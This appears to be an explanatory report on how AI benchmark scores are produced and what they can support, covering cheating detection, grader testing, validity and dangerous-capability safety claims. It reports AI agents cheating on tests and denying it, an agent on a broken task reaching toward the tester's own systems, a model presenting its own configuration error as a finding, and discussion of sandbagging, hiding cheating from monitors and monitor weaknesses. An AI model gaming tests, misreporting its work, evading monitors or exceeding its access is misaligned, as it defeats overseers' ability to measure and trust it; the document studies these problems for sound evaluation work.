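Asking the agent whether it cheated is quicker but unreliable. The models AISI tested did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The reasoning a model writes before it acts is also unreliable evidence. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, and that Claude Opus 4.7 had written no reasoning in 87%. Sometimes a model considered whether an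 action would be cheating and then went ahead.

A second model can read every transcript and flag suspicious ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested this on programming tasks that made cheating easy. The model judge was very good at spotting clear-cut cases, and adding tests hidden from the agent helped little.

Ambiguous cases are harder, and even a good monitor raises many false alarms if cheating is rare. If 10 of 1,000 successful runs involve cheating, a monitor that flags 90% of cheating runs and 2% of honest ones will flag 9 cheating runs and about 20 honest ones. Testers who marked every flagged run as a failure would wrongly fail those 20 honest runs. NIST therefore had people check each case of successful cheating before reporting it.

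Missed cases are a harder problem than false alarms. AISI estimated how many its monitor misses by testing it on examples that people had already found. This doesn't show how well it would catch kinds of cheating that nobody has thought of.

### Preventing shortcuts

Testers can also make cheating harder or less likely. NIST describes tests by the company Scale AI in which blocking a website that hosts many benchmarks lowered models' performance by about 15%. Cutting off the internet altogether would be safer, but some tasks need it. NIST allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software their tasks required, and one agent used it to look up later versions of the code it was supposed to fix.

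Adding a sentence such as "Don't cheat!" to the instructions often reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more on CheatBench after a reminder to do its own work. A reminder also makes the test less like ordinary use, where people rarely list everything an agent must not do.

Faulty tasks can lead models to cheat. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task, making it impossible. The model tried so persistently to get around the problem that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but checking beforehand that the task had a solution would have prevented it.

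### Testing the grader

Before running any model, testers can give the grader work whose quality they already know. The reference solution should pass, and an agent that does nothing or lists every possible answer should fail. Zhu and colleagues also recommend looking for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents fail easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they pass only the hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

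The researchers tried the checklist on CVE-Bench, where agents attack websites with known weaknesses. For one type of attack, the grader looked in a log for a certain command without checking that it had taken effect. This flaw had raised scores by 32.5 points. For another type, practice runs passed so consistently that the researchers suspected a bug, and they found that agents could trigger the success signal without carrying out the attack. Fixing this lowered success rates by 10%.

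However, a passing reference solution is only weak evidence that a grader works. In SWE-Bench Pro, the hidden tests come from the same project changes as the reference solutions, so the two naturally fit together, but the tests rejected other people's correct code. To catch such errors, testers need several different correct solutions, and to catch low coverage they need plausible wrong ones. Both take expert work, and strong agents will still produce solutions that the testers didn't foresee, as happened with CORE-Bench.

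### When detected cheating falls

Developers can train models not to cheat, but the models may instead learn to hide their cheating from the monitor. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says this concern was mainly theoretical until recently.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on what its written reasoning looks like, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. If a later model misbehaves much less, METR could become more worried. It says that outside testers can't determine before release whether such a model has stopped misbehaving or has learned to avoid detection, because they would need deep access to the company's internal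 systems.

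## What a score allows one to claim

Suppose the grader makes no mistakes, no agent cheats, and model A scores 95% on a programming benchmark while model B scores 90%. One reader concludes that A beats B on this test. Another concludes that A can program, and a third that A can take over the maintenance of a company's software. These are claims about a ranking, a skill and a job, and each is harder to collect evidence for than the one before.

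Paul argues in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* that rankings need only reliability, meaning that another measurement would put the models in the same order. Claims about a skill need validity, because the model must also succeed on tasks that differ from the benchmark's.

An essay from the Stanford AIMS Lab distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass and using it as a certificate. A developer using a benchmark to choose between two training methods can work with a rough signal. If the signal is misleading, the developer loses a training cycle and tries something else. When a company cites the same benchmark as proof of what its product can do, a mistake harms the people who relied on the claim.

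### What validity consists of

Psychologists worked out the idea of validity for tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Bean and co-authors apply it to AI in their review of language-model benchmarks, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), because abilities such as "reasoning" are just as hard to observe. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Several kinds of evidence bear on this. For a benchmark of bug fixing, they would be:

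- Face validity: the tasks look like bug fixing to someone who knows the work.
- Content validity: the tasks cover all the important parts of the work, such as finding the bug, fixing it and leaving the rest of the program intact.
- Convergent validity: models that do well on the benchmark also do well on other tests of bug fixing.
- Discriminant validity: the scores agree less closely with tests of other abilities, such as law exams.
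- Criterion validity: the scores agree with an outside standard, such as how often a project's maintainers accept the fixes.

A test can look right and still measure the wrong thing. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic gave the example of safety tests that count how often a model refuses to answer. A model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect score but fail to direct a person in crisis to help.

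Convergent and discriminant validity can be checked with numbers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from the latent factor model, in which one hidden ability drives the scores on several tests:

$$x_{mj} = \lambda_j f_m + \varepsilon_{mj}$$

Suppose that $x_{mj} = \lambda_j f_m + \varepsilon_{mj}$, where $x_{mj}$ is the score of model $m$ on test $j$, $f_m$ is the model's hidden ability, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and $\varepsilon_{mj}$ is everything else that affects the score. If the scores and the ability are on a standard scale and the $\varepsilon$ terms are uncorrelated across tests, the correlation between two tests is the product of their $\lambda$ values. Two maths tests with values of 0.9 and 0.8 should therefore have a correlation of 0.72. If a law exam correlates with both maths tests just as strongly,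 we can't tell from these correlations whether the maths tests measure maths in particular or a general ability that helps with everything.

### Ranking two models

Model rankings stay mostly the same when only the wording of the questions changes. Paul compared how models ranked on the original questions and on 264,761 reworded ones, and found a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) above 0.9. At 0.9, 95% of pairs of models keep their order, so among ten models about two of the 45 pairs would swap places.

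Equal scores are less informative. Two models that both scored 100% differed about 40-fold in how sensitive they were to rewording. A ranking would show a tie, but someone whose customers phrase their questions in many ways would clearly prefer the less sensitive model.

Rewording leaves the grader unchanged, so it can't reveal errors the grader makes on both versions. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), researchers strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the agents' scores fell by 14.56 points on average. The agents' ranking also changed, with a rank correlation (Spearman's ρ, a different measure from Paul's) of 0.82. An earlier method had strengthened the tests for only ten tasks, which lowered scores by 0.70 points and hardly changed the ranking (0.98).

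Stricter tests change the ranking of agents if the weaker tests accepted more incorrect work from some agents than from others. Live-SWE-agent, for example, moved from second place to first, probably because more of its fixes were correct. Stricter tests can also reject correct work. The researchers found and repaired this problem in 53 tasks. A claim that one agent beats another on SWE-bench Verified is therefore specific to the tasks and tests used.

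### Why scores fall on a new test

Paul predicts that scores will collapse when a new benchmark changes the structure of the tasks, and gives two examples. Scores fell from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, and from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, although the models ranked in the same order on both SWE benchmarks. Both drops fit the view that a high score reflects ability on one kind of test and may not extend to the wider skill, but other things changed along with the structure.

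ARC-AGI-2 consists of fixed puzzles, which a model solves by studying examples and giving an answer. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive environments, in which an agent has to explore, work out the goal, plan and remember. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as the first major change of format since 2019. The new scoring is also designed to compare how many actions agents and people need. If the score were simply the human's number of actions divided by the agent's, an agent that solved every level but took ten times as many actions would get 10%. So 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 don't measure quite the same quantity, and part of the drop comes from the change in scoring.

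Later scores on the three versions, which OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, show how much the new format changed the picture.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is two points ahead of Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2 but has only about a quarter of its score on ARC-AGI-3, so the ranking of two models can change with the format of the test. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 means that by September at least one model had whatever models lacked in March. OpenAI ran Astra with its own scaffold, which changes two settings. OpenAI states that the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but they may account for some of the gap between Astra and the other models.

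The drop from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro could come from the length of the tasks alone. If the Pro tasks were four times as long and the model's success rate on each part of the work stayed the same, then under the $p^n$ baseline a model that solves 93.9% of the Verified tasks would solve $0.939^4$, or 77.7%, of the Pro tasks. That is almost exactly Paul's figure. Nobody has measured the Pro tasks as four times as long, but the calculation shows that a 16-point drop could occur without the model lacking any skill. Leaked solutions had also raised scores on Verified, and OpenAI later judged about 30% of the Pro tasks to be broken.

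A score can depend as much on the amount of computing a developer allows as on the test. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) cites the 88% that OpenAI reported on the original ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024 with a practically unlimited budget. On a budget comparable with earlier entries, the score was 53%, not far above the 44.5% averaged by that year's top three contestants.

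Testers can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They can score the old and new tasks by the same rule, give the model the same budget and scaffold on both, and check that people find the two sets about equally hard. OpenAI did part of this for cybersecurity. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI worried that some of them had been in the models' training data. It built a second set from vulnerabilities published between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new set, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

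Memorization may explain much of that fall, but recent vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit. The scoring may differ too, since ExploitBench gives credit for milestones, while OpenAI describes the new results as rates of arbitrary code execution (making the target computer run any program the attacker chooses). Even so, the newer set is the better guide to what Astra can do with a vulnerability it has never seen.

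Schmon concludes more generally in *Measuring the Ruler* that a benchmark is valid only for a particular system. A score of 90% on GSM8K means less for a model trained on thousands of school-maths problems than for one that had never practised them. The Gemma model trained this way became less accurate on linked problems while its GSM8K score kept rising. Schmon therefore treats saturation as evidence about whether the benchmark still measures the skill, and proposes that benchmark papers address this question in a short "Validity Transfer Report".

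### From a skill to a job

A model may have the skills a job requires and still not do the job well enough. In Epoch AI's tests of November 2026, Hong compared Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on tasks from the organization's own work, graded by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

No model met the standard for Epoch AI's employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one, the analysis of a data centre. A claim that a model "can do the job" therefore has to specify a standard, and an employer who usually hires contractors for such work could reach a different verdict from one who needs an employee.

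Epoch AI's researchers give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how useful models are. Benchmarks mostly contain work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them. In the October round, Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needs judgement. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

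Astra could set up an experiment, run it and write up the results, but it didn't connect the missing answers to its own settings. That mistake would be hard to catch with a benchmark of single steps. In the November round, models showed a related weakness. They preferred their own output to better work by people, so an employer can't simply have a model check itself.

Epoch AI's evidence comes from a single organisation and few tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count 11 tasks in the October round. A different choice of tasks could easily change the 17-point gap between the two leading models. It is less likely to change the finding that all six models fell short, because that finding doesn't depend on a precise average.

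The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, videos and web applications, worth about $600 each on average. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, people compare each result with a paid professional's work, and a project counts as a success only if the AI's version is at least as good. The Decoder reports that the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months. Claude Fable 5 achieved the higher rate, succeeding on about 39 projects, compared with about 20 for Claude Opus 4.8.

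The Remote Labor Index still leaves out the part of a freelancer's job where the client would normally answer questions and ask for revisions. It also measures agents working alone, while many employers care most about people working with agents. A person with an agent may do much better, as in the trial that found a twofold speed-up in reproducing scientific papers.

### Claims about dangerous abilities

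Developers and governments also use scores to judge whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, but a score can overstate or understate that risk.

High scores on single steps don't show that a model can complete a dangerous project, because small error rates add up and the model also has to plan the steps and fit the results together. In Anthropic's biology trials, teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 to work on demanding scientific problems. The system card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the model as highly capable of supporting literature reviews and computational analysis. But no report from any trial had yet scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. The model overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

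Failure on the whole project doesn't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability either. Suppose a project has 20 steps, and the model has a 95% chance of getting each of 19 steps right but only a 10% chance on the remaining one. It finishes $0.95^{19} \times 0.1$, or 3.8%, of its attempts, so a tester with ten runs will probably see no successes. If a person who knows how to do the hard step does it for the model, the success rate rises to 38%. A misuser with that expertise would therefore succeed ten times as often as the model does alone.

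A better scaffold can do the same, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, and so can more attempts. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard, four attempts would have solved 96%, so most of the failures must be on tasks that Sol can rarely or never do. The extra attempts still added 13 points, so a test that allows one attempt will underestimate what an attacker can do with four.

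A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could also deliberately underperform on it, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do so because a person told it to, or to improve its chances of release. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe. If a model did sandbag, evaluators could not tell from its low score alone whether it lacked the ability or was hiding it.

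These problems make evidence of inability weaker than evidence of ability. A single honest success on a valid test proves that the model can do the task at least sometimes. Ten failures in ten runs are still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 28% (the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval), and that bound applies only to the scaffold, budget and level of human help that the testers used. A careful safety claim includes those limits. For example, evidence can support "none of ten runs, each with 100 million tokens, finished the attack", but usually not "the model cannot carry out the attack".

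### When the safety tests saturate

Developers used to argue that their models were safe because the models failed tests of component skills, and a model that can't do the parts of a dangerous task can't do the whole. The strongest models now pass many of these tests. Passing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but its developer can no longer make this argument.

According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests for the ability to automate AI research by February 2026, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. People who use a model every day know things that no benchmark measures, but 16 is a small sample, and all the respondents work for the company whose model is under review. Even if all 16 agreed that the model couldn't replace a researcher, up to 19% of similar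 staff might disagree, going by the Wilson interval.

By August, Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate and no longer captured gains in ability, according to a company statement reported in a news story on Webull. The company rated the risk from automated research as low but was less confident than before. It found that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its speed.

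That last judgement is hard to check, because the estimated speed-up is just under the threshold and too uncertain to support a confident claim either way. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR that AI was accelerating Anthropic's research about 1.9-fold, and possibly as much as threefold. The estimate was for a stronger internal model than the released Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz thinks that the two models are close in ability and that Anthropic couldn't confidently claim to be below its threshold.

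In biology, Anthropic has moved from question sets to trials with experts. One version of the Mythos 5.2 trial used a problem about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and another used a problem about rare earths. In the bacteriophage group, 13 of 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth group. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

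Such trials come closer to real misuse than multiple-choice questions do, because people supply the missing steps. But the participants only guessed how they would have done without the model, and nobody measured it. The teams also had problems with the software around the model, so better software could have produced better reports. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed Anthropic's next threshold for biology, but objects that the company hasn't made clear what result would count as crossing it.

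OpenAI's case for GPT-6 Astra rests on different evidence, because the company concluded that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and the question was how far the ability extends. Besides the set of recent vulnerabilities, OpenAI used assessments by experts, who found that Astra, with its safeguards turned off, could use previously unknown vulnerabilities to run its own code in well-protected browsers. One convincing demonstration is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, so a saturated benchmark is less of an obstacle for OpenAI than for Anthropic, which is trying to rule an ability out.

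### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments several times in 2026, and tended to agree with the conclusions while finding the support for them inadequate. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 (actions in pursuit of aims its developers didn't intend) was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without major incidents. In May, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and again agreed with the conclusion, but found that the report's evidence did not adequately support it.

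Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument about misalignment into numbered claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (abilities to act harmfully without anyone noticing), that unknown, severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the damage if such misalignment existed. The company lists ways it could be wrong, including that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that abilities may change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than expected.

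METR published its review of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

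A case for low risk that rests mainly on a model's limited abilities depends on tests that can still reveal those limits. As those tests saturate, the case gets weaker even if nothing else about the model changes. The alternative is to rely more on safeguards and on evidence about the model's aims, which Jurkovic and colleagues found less convincing.

The terms of the review also affect how far one can rely on it. It was fairly brief, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. The reviewers had much more access to internal data for METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But it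 thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, while Anthropic had judged that they had not.

METR could disagree in such detail because it saw unpublished material. Other readers have to judge a claim by what the developer publishes.

### What a report has to state

To check a claim, a reader needs to know what the agent did, under what conditions, and how the testers scored it. For the tax agent that submitted its form in two of ten runs, a small table would be a sufficient report (entries not mentioned earlier are invented).

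| Item | Entry for the tax agent |
|---|---|
| End-to-end success | 2 of 10 runs, 95% interval from 6% to 51% |
| Progress | Last step completed in each run: 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 |
| Runs | All 10 runs counted, none repeated or discarded |
| Budget | At most 50 actions and $2 per run, medium reasoning setting |
| Scaffold | Name and version, with a browser and a spreadsheet program |
| Grader | A program checks the tax office's database |
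| Contamination | Testers wrote the invoices after the model's training cutoff |
| Cheating | People read all 10 transcripts and found none. A cheating run would count as a failure |

Each line prevents a particular misreading. Without the second, readers couldn't tell that the agent fails at submission and not earlier. Without the budget, they couldn't tell whether more actions would have helped. Without the last line, a future score might rise because an agent had learned to write to the database directly. If the claim is that a model is not dangerous, the report should also state how much help people gave the model, whether its safeguards were on, and what result would have changed the developer's mind.

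Two public documents recommend much of this. NIST's draft guidance of January 2026, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose, running it and reporting the results, in any subject. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers only reporting, and its first version is for tests of chemical and biological abilities. It was written for the reports that companies publish with new models. Under the standard, these reports should explain which threat a test bears on, how the company got the best performance out of the model, how people score on the same test, and how the result influenced the company's decision. NIST's guidance is more useful for designing a test, and STREAM for judging whether a safety claim follows from the results.

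Company reports meet these demands unevenly. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives several of the necessary details. It reports SRE-Bench results separately for one attempt and four, identifies the change of scaffold on ARC-AGI-3, and adds a set of recent vulnerabilities to check for contamination. It also notes that an Anthropic report used modified tasks and grading for OSWorld 2.0, so readers can't compare those figures directly with OpenAI's.

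Other details in the announcement weaken its claims. Each score is the highest that OpenAI obtained at any reasoning setting. If four settings are equally good and chance moves each score by about one point, the best of the four will on average be about one point too high. The tables give no error ranges. The table labels the 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 as a partial score, but the main text omits the label. A reader could mistake the number for the share of office tasks that Astra finished, which can't be determined from the partial score.

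Benchmark developers have gaps in their reporting too, as Zhu and colleagues found with their checklist. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart announced Epoch AI's verdicts on a further set of benchmarks. One was verified, three were flawed, and the reviewers didn't have enough information to judge another four.
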